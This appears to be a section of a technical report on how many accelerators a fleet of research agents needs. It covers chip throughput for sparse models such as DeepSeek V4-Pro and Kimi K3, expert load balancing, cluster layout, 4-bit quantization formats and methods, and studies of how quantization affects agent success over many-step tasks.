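Patel and colleagues publish ratios for the H100 rather than its throughput per chip. In February 2026, they compared GB200 and GB300 racks running R1 at 4 bits with H100 servers running it at 8 bits, with expert parallelism across servers. At 75 tokens a second per user, a GB200 delivered up to 55 times as many tokens as an H100. At 116 tokens a second, a GB200 delivered 98 times as many and a GB300 delivered 100 times as many. When both systems ran at 8 bits, the GB300 delivered at most 65 times as many.

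These ratios are a poor guide to a fleet of slow agents. A GB200 does 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100 and reads memory 2.4 times as fast, so most of the gap must come from the demand for speed, which forces the H100s to work with tiny batches. The GB200's advantage in tokens per dollar was 65 times at 116 tokens a second per user but 9.7 times at 40, and it is probably smaller at the reference agent's speed. Even so, converting chips into H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed would count a GB200 as about 2.5 H100s, which could greatly underestimate what a rack of them can do with a sparse model.

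According to Quilici and colleagues, the H200, an H100 with more memory, can serve V4-Pro to a few agents at a cost similar to newer chips. With many agents, it runs out of memory and falls behind the newer chips.

### Faster software after a model's release

The same chips can serve several times as many agents a few weeks after a model's release. DeepSeek released V4-Pro on April 24, 2026, and InferenceX tested it from the first day. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that, at 50 tokens a second per user, B200 servers went from 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt to nearly 500,000 by June 5. At 2.17 kW per chip, that is about 650 tokens a second per chip at first and nearly 1,100 by June 5. B300 servers became three times as fast in less than a week, partly because they were run in groups of 4 chips instead of 8.

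The gain was larger on GB300 racks. At the same user speed, PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports about 2,200 tokens a second per chip in April and 11,200 in June. Some of the fivefold increase came from speculative decoding, which the April runs did not use. Shan and colleagues attribute much of the rest to larger expert groups, of 16 chips instead of 8, and to more prefill chips for each decode group. In the May comparison above, which used different software and no speculative decoding, the GB300 reached only about 940 tokens a second at this speed.

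The largest increase mostly reflects a slow starting point. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* reports that throughput on AMD's MI355X rose from 20 to 2,256 tokens a second per chip in 26 days. On the first day, the software lacked fast routines for most of the model, and each user received 2.4 tokens a second.

New software can also damage a model's output without crashing. V4-Pro's vectors have 7,168 numbers, but a routine in Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM software was written for 4,096. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that rejected the larger size, and for more than a week the default settings produced invalid text. A group running its own fleet would have to test for such errors.

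A fleet-size estimate based on one month's benchmark can therefore be several times too high a few months later, but only if engineers keep improving the software for those chips. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* notes that the H100 and H200 need custom routines and 32-chip arrangements to serve Kimi K3 quickly, and that no one had written those routines. AI agents may soon do this work. Moonshot AI says that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimizing such routines.

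### Uneven load and copies of busy experts

The calculations so far leave out uneven routing. In *CRAFT*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured the load on each expert in DeepSeek R1. The busiest expert received 2.5 times the average load in one layer and more than 27 times the average in another, where two experts together handled about 20% of all tokens.

If each of 64 chips holds 4 of R1's 256 experts per layer, the chip with the busiest expert has nearly seven times the average chip's work, and the other 63 have to wait for it. With one expert on each of 256 chips, the busiest chip would have 27 times the average. Larger groups of chips save reading time but lose more time to uneven load.

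Operators put copies of busy experts on several chips. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (Huang, Lou and Xiao, 2026) models the time for a layer as the largest r/c of any expert, where r is the number of tokens the expert receives and c is the number of chips that hold it. The paper describes how DeepSeek used 320 chips for decoding with V3, placing each of the model's 256 experts on its own chip and copies of the busiest ones on the other 64. DeepSeek recalculated the placement about every ten minutes.

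Copies of experts take up memory that the agents' contexts also need. DeepSeek's widely used balancing tool puts at least one extra expert per layer on every chip, so 64 chips hold at least 64 per layer, although Zhao and colleagues found little benefit beyond 16. When Kimi K2 ran on 48 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, these copies took up 75% of the memory available for contexts and cut throughput by 46% compared with no copies.

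CRAFT, a method from Zhao and colleagues, makes more copies of experts in layers where the load is very uneven and few or none in other layers. On 64 A100s, it made about a seventh as many copies as the standard tool and delivered 14% more throughput on average, and 20% more at best. Compared with making no copies, it raised throughput by 42% on German and Japanese documents, which loaded the experts very unevenly, but by only 14% on scientific papers and narrative text. Research agents probably have workloads closer to the second case, at least when they work in English.

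### Recommended sizes for Kimi K3

An efficient system for Kimi K3 can be much larger than the smallest one that can run it. The model's weights take up about 1,560 GB and would need 20 H100s. AMD (2026) ran it on a single server of 8 MI355X chips, each with 1.5 times the memory of a B200, but did not aim for peak performance. vLLM's recipe uses two H200 servers. Nvidia's Dynamo documentation lists 32 H200s or 16 GB200s for each copy of the model.

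Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators in a single high-speed network, because larger networks make inference more efficient. Sixty-four is eight times the number in AMD's system. The recommendation makes sense for a company with many thousands of users, but a small fleet can run K3 on fewer chips, with less throughput from each one.

### Small and scattered clusters

Zhao and colleagues measured this loss for Kimi K2 on A100 servers. With CRAFT, throughput rose by a factor of 1.65 from 48 chips to 64, and by a further factor of 1.6 from 64 to 96. Doubling the number of chips therefore gave 2.6 times the throughput, so each chip delivered about a quarter less in the 48-chip cluster than in the 96-chip one. The smaller cluster holds more experts on each chip, which leaves less memory for contexts.

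The R1 table shows how much throughput per chip is lost when only 8 chips share fast links. A chip in a B200 server delivered 13% less than one in a GB200 rack at 25 tokens a second per user, and 77% less at 125 tokens a second. The loss is therefore modest for a fleet of slow agents with enough work to fill its servers.

A small system also gains little from making the model sparser. AutoTrust AI Lab's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-4E* is a version of V4-Flash that uses 4 experts per token instead of 6, with all other weights unchanged. The developers report only 8% to 11% more throughput from a third less computation, and that reduction applies only to the routed experts. The model's active parameters fall by only 15%, from about 13 billion to 11 billion, and the time spent reading weights falls even less. According to FriendliAI's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-4E* page, which gives the full test conditions,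 the two versions ran on a single B300 and each solved 157 of 164 short programming problems. Those problems are too easy to show whether a research agent would perform worse with the sparser model.

Clusters in different places lose much more, because expert parallelism does not work over long distances. V4-Pro's 122 exchanges per pass have to happen one after another. If each takes 1 ms to travel between two sites, an agent receives at most 8 tokens a second, well below the reference agent's 20. Bandwidth is also a problem, because giving each chip a connection of 10 gigabits a second would allow about 120 tokens a second per chip, enough for 6 agents.

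A group with scattered chips can instead give each site a block of consecutive layers, an arrangement called *pipeline parallelism*. Each token's data then crosses between sites only once per block. Servers of 8 H100s, each reading its share of the weights in turn, take about 30 ms to read V4-Pro's 800 GB, so an agent could still receive up to 33 tokens a second. But while one site works on a batch, the other sites need batches of their own, so the fleet has to split its agents into one batch per site. With two sites, each reading of the weights serves half as many tokens, so each chip delivers half as much as it would in a single fast cluster of the same size. With four sites, it delivers a quarter. The loss shrinks only when the fleet has so many agents that arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights.

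## Low-precision weights: formats, methods and hardware saved

Small clusters lose much of their throughput because each chip spends its time reading weights. Quantization makes the weights faster to read and lets the model fit on fewer chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI already release their largest models with most of the weights at 4 bits instead of the usual 16. A group that downloads one of these models gets this saving without doing the quantization, but can't get it again by quantizing those weights to 4 bits.

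### What the bits encode

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, some bits give an exponent, which sets the size of the number, and the rest, the mantissa, give its digits. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for AI, has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. The common FP8 format has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits. FP4 has 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit, which leaves only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with either sign. INT4 uses its 4 bits for the whole numbers from −8 to 7. These are evenly spaced, whereas FP4 values are closer together near zero, where most weights lie.

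FP4 has only eight magnitudes, so if a single factor scaled a whole matrix to make its largest weight 6, the format's maximum, every weight smaller than 1/24 of the largest would round to zero. Low-precision formats therefore divide the weights into small blocks and store a scale for each block. The chip multiplies each stored value by its block's scale to recover the weight. *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (2023) describes this design for the MX family of formats, which includes MXFP4. Nvidia's NVFP4 also stores FP4 values but uses smaller blocks and finer scales.

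| Format | Exponent and mantissa bits | Weights that share a scale | Bits per weight, with scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 and 7 | no scale | 16 |
| FP8 | 4 and 3 | often 16,384 | about 8 |
| INT4 | whole numbers | often 32 to 128 | 4.1 to 4.5 |
| MXFP4 | 2 and 1 | 32 | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | 2 and 1 | 16 | 4.5 |

The quantization scales make a 4-bit model up to 13% larger than it would be at exactly 4 bits per weight. They add about 50 GB to the 1.55 trillion expert weights of V4-Pro.

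### Rounding a block to 4 bits

MXFP4 allows only powers of two as scales, which lets the chip apply them with simple shift operations, as *MicroMix* (2025) explains. *M2XFP* (2026) gives the rule for choosing the scale S:

S = 2^⌊log₂(max / 4)⌋

Here max is the largest magnitude in the block, 4 is the largest power of two that FP4 can represent, and the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. A real block has 32 weights, but this example uses eight. The largest weight below is 0.90, and 0.90/4 is 0.225. Rounding that down to a power of two gives S = 0.125.

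| Weight | Weight / 0.125 | Nearest FP4 value | MXFP4 result | NVFP4 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7.20 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| −0.42 | −3.36 | −3 | −0.375 | −0.45 |
| 0.26 | 2.08 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| 0.11 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| −0.07 | −0.56 | −0.5 | −0.0625 | −0.075 |
| 0.03 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 4.40 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| −0.18 | −1.44 | −1.5 | −0.1875 | −0.15 |

MXFP4 reduces the largest weight from 0.90 to 0.75, because dividing 0.90 by the scale of 0.125 gives 7.2, which is above the FP4 maximum of 6. NVFP4 divides the largest weight by 6 to get a scale of 0.15. It stores the scale in FP8 and uses one 32-bit factor for the whole matrix. The squared errors in this block add up to 0.028 with MXFP4 and 0.008 with NVFP4, and the difference comes mostly from the largest weight. If the largest weight were 0.75, both formats would use the same scale.

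In either format, an outlier makes the other weights in its block less accurate. If the first weight were 8 instead of 0.90, the MXFP4 scale would rise to 2. The 0.55 would round to 1, and the other six weights would round to zero.

Activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs, cause the same problem when the chip rounds them to 4 bits too. SK Telecom added a gate to each layer of its Korean model A.X K2 to limit extreme activations. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the gate slowed training by about 5%, which SK Telecom accepted partly to make 4-bit serving more accurate.

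### Rounding a finished model

Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model without retraining it. The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest available value, as in the table. But the model multiplies each weight by an activation, so the same rounding error changes the product 100 times as much when the activation is 100 times as large.

Engineers therefore run a small set of texts through the model, a step called *calibration*, and record the inputs X that reach each layer. As Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QDA*, describe it, most methods then look for the rounded matrix Q(W) that makes this error as small as possible:

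‖X·Wᵀ − X·Q(W)ᵀ‖²

AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) protects weights that are multiplied by large activations. It multiplies these weights by a factor before rounding and divides the activations by the same factor, which would leave the exact product unchanged. For example, the weight of 0.03 in the table contributes 0.6 to the output when its activation is 20. MXFP4 rounds the weight to zero, so the whole contribution is lost. With a factor of 4, the weight becomes 0.12, which rounds to 0.125, and the activation becomes 5, so the contribution is 0.625. The size of the factor is limited because it applies to every weight multiplied by the same activation. If one of these becomes the largest weight in its block, it raises the scale, and the other weights in the block are rounded more coarsely.

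Another widely used method, GPTQ, rounds the matrix one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to cancel the error so far. Neither AWQ nor GPTQ is always better. On Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, Li and colleagues found that AWQ was 5.1 points more accurate than GPTQ with 4-bit weights but 12.3 points less accurate with 3-bit weights.

An AI agent can now find a good combination of quantization methods, a task that used to take an expert's time. Li and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a library of 21 methods and a quick way to score each attempt. Claude's search for GLM-5.3-Flash, a sparse model with 320 billion parameters, took 6.5 hours on 16 GB300 chips. The resulting NVFP4 version kept 98.3% of the FP8 model's accuracy, compared with 96.9% for Nvidia's released version.

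Sparse models are harder to calibrate because some experts see very few of the calibration tokens. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence faced this problem with the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which has 375 billion parameters and uses 8 of 192 experts per token. NVFP4 fixes part of the activation scale in advance from the largest value seen in calibration, so an expert that sees few tokens could get a scale that is too small and cuts off large values. To avoid this, the team sent every calibration token through every expert. This can make the scales larger than necessary, but losing some detail in small values does less harm than cutting off large ones.

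### Training with rounded weights

Quantization-aware training lets the model adapt to the rounding of its weights. Training works by measuring how the model's error changes when a weight changes slightly. But a slight change usually leaves the rounded weight unchanged, so the measured effect is zero and the model learns nothing. The usual solution, the *straight-through estimator*, rounds the weights when calculating the model's output but ignores the rounding when calculating the corrections to the weights.

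DeepSeek used this method for V4's experts during post-training, the stage in which a model that can already predict text learns to follow instructions and use tools. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, each training step goes as follows:

1. The training software keeps a master copy of every weight in 32 bits.
2. It rounds the master weights to MXFP4 and converts the result to FP8. The conversion loses nothing, because FP8 has two more exponent bits, and these can absorb the differences between the scales of neighbouring blocks.
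3. The model computes its output with the FP8 weights.
4. The software calculates the correction for each FP8 weight and applies it directly to the 32-bit master weight.

Suppose a master weight is 0.26 and its block has a scale of 0.125, so the model computes with the nearest multiple, 0.25. If each training step adds 0.01 to the master weight, the model still computes with 0.25 for the first five steps. The sixth step brings the master weight to 0.32, past the midpoint of 0.3125, and the model then computes with 0.375. Small corrections add up in the master copy until they change the 4-bit value, and the surrounding weights adapt to the rounded values the model uses.

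During reinforcement learning, the model also generates text, which the training software scores. DeepSeek generates this text with real 4-bit weights, so the model behaves in training as it will in use. When SK Telecom trained A.X K2 in one FP8 format and generated text in another with different scales, the model's rewards became unstable and then collapsed. A run that used the same format for both was stable.

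DeepSeek stores the routed experts in FP4 and most other weights in FP8. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* reports that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with MXFP4 weights from the supervised fine-tuning stage onward and did not quantize the attention parts, the shared experts or the output layer. Leaving these parts at higher precision takes little extra memory, because the routed experts hold nearly all the weights (97% in *K2-Horizon*). When the K2 Team also converted the attention and dense layers to FP8, the model shrank by only 6 GiB out of 364, and its average score on three tests fell by 0.9 points.

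### Memory

Storing weights in fewer bits saves memory, time spent reading memory, and sometimes arithmetic. The memory saving is the most certain because it does not depend on the chip or software. A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters and needs 646 GB at FP8 but 370 GB at NVFP4. The table gives the memory for the weights alone and the number of H100s that could hold them.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
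|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, 375 billion parameters | 758 GB, 10 H100s | 391 GB, 5 H100s | 230 GB, 3 H100s |
| A.X K2, 688 billion parameters | – | 646 GB, 9 H100s | 370 GB, 5 H100s |

vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300* (February 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 fits on two GB300 chips with 4-bit weights but needs four with FP8. Three chips have enough memory for the 671 GB of 8-bit weights, but the software has to divide the model evenly among the chips, so groups usually have two, four or eight. GLM-5.3-Flash also needs fewer chips at lower precision, fitting on one GB300 with NVFP4 instead of two with FP8.

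Quantizing the weights does not shrink the agents' context cache. The largest K2-Horizon model caches about 250 kB per token, so an agent with 128,000 tokens of context needs 32 GB. A fleet of 40 such agents would need 26 H100s with 16-bit weights and 19 with 4-bit weights. The seven chips saved are 70% of those needed for the weights alone, but only 27% of the fleet's total. Kimi K2.6's cache is several times smaller per token, so quantization would save a much larger share of the chips in a fleet running that model.

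### Memory reading

Halving the bytes per weight can nearly double how fast a chip generates output, but it speeds up input processing less because that takes more arithmetic per byte. vLLM compared FP4 and FP8 versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 on four GB300s. FP4 processed input only 14% faster, but on requests with 2,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, it generated twice as many output tokens per second.

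Part of that doubling came from memory capacity. With FP8 weights, the context memory often filled up and new requests had to wait, but with FP4 weights the same requests filled only about a quarter of it. A fleet small enough to leave memory free would gain only from the faster reading.

The gain also shrinks as texts get longer. With one agent and a text of 512,000 tokens, the largest K2-Horizon model reads 122 GiB of context memory and 47 GiB of 16-bit weights for every token it writes. Cutting the weights to 4 bits would save at most about 35 GiB of that 169 GiB total.

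### Arithmetic

Whether 4-bit weights also speed up the multiplication depends on the precision of the activations. Nvidia's current Blackwell chips, including the B200 and GB300, multiply in FP4 only when both weights and activations are in FP4. Nvidia gives the newest of them a peak of 15 petaFLOPS in NVFP4, three times the FP8 rate. V4-Pro and Kimi K3 combine 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations, which DeepSeek says is no faster than FP8 by FP8 on existing hardware. In theory, future chips could make this combination a third more efficient. The H100 has no FP4 arithmetic, so 4-bit weights save only memory and the time needed to read them.

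Lee, Lee and Alistarh (2026), in *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, tested Kimi K2.5, a model with one trillion parameters, on a server with eight B200s. In its released format, with INT4 weights and 16-bit activations, the model generated 2,108 output tokens a second. Converting the experts to NVFP4 for both weights and activations raised this to about 7,600. The test ran 500 short requests at once, which favours fast arithmetic, so a fleet with few agents or long texts would gain less.

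SK Telecom tested inputs closer in length to an agent's, with 32 simultaneous requests on one B200 server. For inputs of 32,000 to 120,000 tokens, A.X K2 processed 1.65 to 1.7 times as many tokens a second at NVFP4 as at FP8. But nearly all of those tokens were new input, whereas most of an agent's input is already in the cache.

Four-bit activations slightly reduce accuracy. With 4-bit weights, the K2 Team's largest model averaged 0.74 points below its 16-bit version across three tests when the activations were also 4-bit, 0.07 points below with 8-bit activations, and 0.75 points above with 16-bit activations. The team ran each test once, and a quantized model is unlikely to be better than the original, so differences of this size could be noise. The team released the version with 4-bit activations for its speed.

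### Losses on ordinary tests at 4 bits

In tests that ask for a single answer, 4-bit models do nearly as well as 8-bit ones. SK Telecom compared the 8-bit and 4-bit versions of A.X K2, before post-training, on eleven tests in Korean and English. The average score fell from 78.95 at FP8 to 78.19 at NVFP4. Three scores rose, including HumanEval, a programming test, which gained 1.2 points. The largest losses were on the mathematics tests, where GSM8K fell from 80.2 to 77.7 and MATH from 60.5 to 58.1.

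Mathematics may suffer more because its answers have many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. The same pattern appears in the reasoning model GLM-5.3-Flash. Its score on competition mathematics was 84.8 at FP8. At NVFP4, it was 83.3 with the recipe from Li and colleagues' search, 80.9 with Nvidia's and 78.8 with Red Hat AI's. The choice of recipe therefore changed the score by up to 4.5 points, more than the 1.5 points lost with the best recipe. A research agent's work has many more steps than a mathematics problem, so these tests may not predict the agent's performance on a long task.

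Small models lose more accuracy than large ones when quantized. The K2 Team released most of its models in a set of formats for personal computers, the most compressed of which stores weights in about 4 bits. On seven tests, the models with 32 and 36 billion parameters lost nothing on average in that format. The 7-billion model lost 2.1 points, the 3.7-billion model 6.9 and the 0.9-billion model 5.3. A group that quantizes a small model therefore can't count on the full saving from both. The team cautions that its tests used short texts and did not measure accuracy on very long ones.

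### Below 4 bits

At 3 bits, simple methods fail and only training preserves most of the model's accuracy. Li and colleagues measured Qwen3.5-9B's average accuracy on mathematics, science, programming and instruction following at 74.2 with 16-bit weights and 71.8 with the best public 4-bit recipe. With 3-bit weights, it fell to 15.5 with AWQ and about 28 with GPTQ. GSQ, which trains the rounded weights to reproduce the original model's outputs, reached 65.2. The larger Qwen3.8-27B lost less with GSQ, falling from 79.5 to 77.7.

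Lee and colleagues tested three ways to compress Kimi K2.5's experts to between 2 and 3 bits per weight. GSQ quantizes them to 2 bits. REAP removes half of the experts and keeps the rest at INT4. Their own method, MoESQ, sets half of the weights inside each expert to zero, in a pattern that Blackwell chips can skip, and stores the others in NVFP4. This sparsity is separate from the sparsity of expert routing. The average score in the table covers six tests of general knowledge and basic reasoning.

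| Version of Kimi K2.5 | Bits per expert weight | Average score | Output tokens a second, 8 B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released, INT4 | 4.5 | 82.4 | 2,108 |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 81.9 | about 7,600 |
| MoESQ, half the weights removed | 2.75 | 79.2 | 8,983 |
| REAP, half the experts removed | 2.25 | 80.8 | 3,190 |
| GSQ, 2 bits | 2.13 | 77.7 | 3,811 |

REAP and GSQ cut the memory for the experts by about half, but they run at less than half the speed of plain NVFP4 because they multiply in 16 bits. MoESQ skips half of the multiplications but is only 18% faster than NVFP4.

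Compressed models lose more accuracy on harder problems. With MoESQ, Kimi K2.5 fell from 95.7% to 84.7% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and from 89.5% to 76.5% on GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, while its score on the easier MATH-500 stayed at 96%. Lee and colleagues did not report these tests for REAP or GSQ, so those versions may have a similar loss despite their good general scores. Under JSQ, an older method of combining sparsity and quantization, the model scored 7% on AIME. It also reached the limit of 65,536 tokens without finishing on 88% of its answers, often because it was stuck in a loop, and a fleet would need hardware to generate all those tokens.

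Ternary models go further, allowing each weight only the values −1, 0 and 1, which takes about 1.6 bits. Rounding a finished model this coarsely destroys most of what it has learned, so developers train these models with ternary weights from the start. Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T, from 2025, has about 2 billion parameters. Anyone who wanted a ternary model the size of V4-Pro would have to pay for a full training run without knowing whether the result would be as good.

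The published sizes of the leading open models therefore already reflect the roughly fourfold cut from 16 bits to 4. V4-Pro would take 3,200 GB at 16 bits, and DeepSeek's released version takes a little over 800 GB. Another fourfold cut would fit the model on three H100s instead of about ten, but would leave only about one bit per weight, including its share of the scale. Going from 4 bits to 2 would at best halve the memory, and the evidence from Kimi K2.5 suggests the model would lose about five points even on general tests.

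## What low precision costs an agent over a long task

Storing a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 8 lowers scores by a point or two on tests that ask for a single answer. A research agent produces hundreds of outputs, and each depends on the earlier ones. An error rate too small to notice in single answers could therefore ruin many tasks, depending on how often the agent corrects its mistakes.

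### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent takes n steps, makes an error at each step with probability e, and repairs a fraction r of its errors. If any unrepaired error ruins the task, the probability of success is

p = (1 − e·(1 − r))^n

The table shows what happens if quantization doubles the error rate from 0.1% to 0.2% per step.

| Steps | 0.1% errors, no repair | 0.2% errors, no repair | 0.1% errors, half repaired | 0.2% errors, half repaired |
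|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.95% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 98% | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| 200 | 82% | 67% | 90% | 82% |
| 500 | 61% | 37% | 78% | 61% |

A test would need more than 20,000 single answers from each version to detect the difference in the first row reliably. Over 200 steps without repair, the same difference lowers the success rate by 15 percentage points. Repairing half of the errors exactly offsets the doubled error rate, and an agent that repaired nine in ten would succeed 96% of the time even at the higher rate.

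The formula assumes that errors are independent and that quantization does not change r. It also treats every unrepaired error as fatal, which makes it pessimistic.

### More failed calls behind an unchanged score

Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, measured both the errors and the repairs. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles a customer's request by talking to a simulated user and calling tools that change a database. They ran each of its 114 shop tasks and 114 phone-company tasks four times, which gave 456 episodes for each combination of model, domain and precision. They tested four models in both domains and two older ones in the phone domain only. They ran each model with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit weights, always with 16-bit activations.

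No final score changed by a statistically significant amount. For 4-bit weights in the phone domain, the results were as follows.

| Model | Score, 16 bits | Score, 4 bits | Calls to tools outside the list, 16 bits | Calls to tools outside the list, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% | 65.4% | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 54.2% | 50.7% | 19.3% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 96.3% | 96.9% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
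| Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 91.6% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The last two columns show how often the agent called a tool that it did not have. For Gemma-4-31B, this rate doubled at 4 bits but did not rise at 8 bits. Nearly all of these calls were to real tools that only the customer could use, such as the airplane mode switch on the customer's phone. The 16-bit model made the same mistake, and only 3 of the 4-bit model's 1,646 wrong calls named a tool that the 16-bit model had never tried to use.

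The score hardly changed because τ²-bench lets an agent make ten failed calls before it ends the episode. Gemma-4-31B made 1.45 failed calls per episode at 16 bits and 3.64 at 4 bits, but it recovered after 55% of failures at both precisions. Jang and colleagues calculated from the logs how many episodes would have succeeded under a stricter limit. The gap between the two versions was 1.3 points with ten failures allowed, 7.5 with five and 16.7 with two. No other model's gap widened by more than 0.2 points. The team did not rerun the agents under the stricter limits, and the effect appeared in only one of the ten combinations of model and domain, so its size in other settings is uncertain.

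Jang and colleagues attribute the pattern to near-ties between possible next tokens. Rounding the weights slightly shifts each token's score, which matters only when the top two scores are almost equal. A model that rarely errs at full precision has few near-ties, so rounding does little harm. A high error rate at full precision is a warning sign, but it does not predict how much the rate will rise after rounding. Gemma-4-26B-A4B started at almost the same error rate as Gemma-4-31B, but its increase was not statistically significant.

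The damage was also easy to repair. The team added a prompt that listed the agent's tools and told it to diagnose each failed call. With this prompt, only 2.9% of the 4-bit Gemma-4-31B's calls were to tools it lacked, and its score rose to 71.3%, above the 66.7% that the 16-bit model scored without the prompt. Without the prompt, the 4-bit version made 29% more tool calls per episode than the 16-bit one, which used up some of the computation that quantization saved.

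A research agent that works in a command line can usually recover from a mistyped command, because it gets an error message and can try again. It is harder to recover from starting a long training run with the wrong settings, or from a mistake in analysis that produces a plausible number and no error message.

### Other tests of 4-bit agents

The test most like long research work comes from software security. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a program's source code and a description of a known flaw. The agent had to write an input that made the program crash. It could test as many inputs as it liked within two hours, so it worked by forming, testing and revising hypotheses. On the four hardest of the ten tasks, the median run of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 made over 70 tool calls.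 Each version attempted every task three times, and the table gives its number of successes in 30 runs.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21 | 21 | – |

The quantized versions did not use more tokens, and most finished sooner. On the hard tasks, the 8-bit Qwen3.8 succeeded in 8 of 12 runs and the 16-bit version in 4, partly because the 16-bit version was slower and often ran out of time. On the easier tasks, the 8-bit version succeeded in 13 of 18 runs and the 16-bit version in 17. One cause was that the 8-bit agent, unlike the 16-bit agent, did not put time limits on commands that might hang, and sometimes got stuck. With 30 runs per version, the experiment could miss a ten-point drop in success rate.

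*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) compared three sizes of Qwen 3.5 and also found no clear effect of precision. The 16-bit agents scored between 8.0 points lower and 1.3 points higher than the 4-bit ones.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 115 programming-contest problems from the OJBench benchmark, with three attempts per problem. The agents could run their code up to five times before submitting it. None of the four models, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, showed a statistically significant drop in problems solved at 4 bits with either AWQ or GPTQ. But the problems were very hard for these models, so the test had little power to detect a loss. The best model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved 13.9% of them at 16 bits, 10.7% with AWQ and 11.0% with GPTQ. If that drop is real, each solved problem takes about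 1.3 times as many attempts.

Quantization changed the agents' behaviour more than their scores. At 16 bits, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 by running and revising it. With AWQ, it solved none without running code and 25 by running and revising it, so testing code made up for weaker first drafts. Another model, Devstral, crashed less often after quantization but gave more wrong answers and ran out of time more often. This is worse for research, because an agent can tell from a crash that something is wrong but may not notice a wrong result.

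An older benchmark, *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2025), found larger losses when it tested 15 models on twelve agentic tasks. Quantization to 4 bits lowered scores by 1% to 3% on tool use and on planning a sequence of steps, but by 10% to 15% on "real-world applications". These include simulated science experiments, text adventure games and planning puzzles, in which an agent must act many times in a row. The models in this part of the study had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and all date from early 2025 or before, so the result may reflect small model size more than task length.

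Of these studies, only *QuantClaw* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on very large models. The team ran six models on 104 office-style tasks, six times each, first at 16 or 8 bits and then in NVFP4.

| Model | Total parameters | Score at 16 or 8 bits | Score at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 71.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 70.5 | 69.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 229 billion | 67.6 | 68.2 |
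| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 66.9 | 65.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30 billion | 63.7 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 42.7 | 41.1 |

The three largest models gained or lost about one point, and the three smaller ones lost between 1.4 and 3.4 points. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve in which the loss shrinks steadily as model size grows. GLM-5's gain of 1.4% lies almost exactly on that curve, so the curve seems to count gains as losses and to show only that larger models change less.

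Coding and command-line tasks lost the most, while research, reading and retrieval tasks lost the least. The average task took about a minute, so "research" here probably means looking things up. Running experiments involves mostly code and command lines, so research agents that do it may lose more than the research tasks did. The results for any single type of task are uncertain, because the 104 tasks were spread over 24 types.

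### Prompts, scoring and chance

The measured effect of quantization on an agent can depend on how its prompt is worded. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, tested whether agents retry a tool that fails once and then works. Hu ran 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20 order-processing tasks, using five differently worded prompts. For Qwen, the 4-bit version's recovery rate was 50 percentage points higher under one prompt, while the 8-bit version's was 35 points higher under another. For Llama, the 8-bit version matched the 4-bit version or beat it by up to 20 points.

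The scoring rule also affected the comparison. Under one prompt, the 8-bit Llama was 28.3 points ahead of the 4-bit version across all the tasks, but it often submitted a formula such as 200.0 × 0.5 instead of the result. When Hu accepted only plain numbers, the 4-bit version was 15 points ahead. The experiment shows that a result from one prompt may not hold for another, but it had too few tasks to show which precision recovers better.

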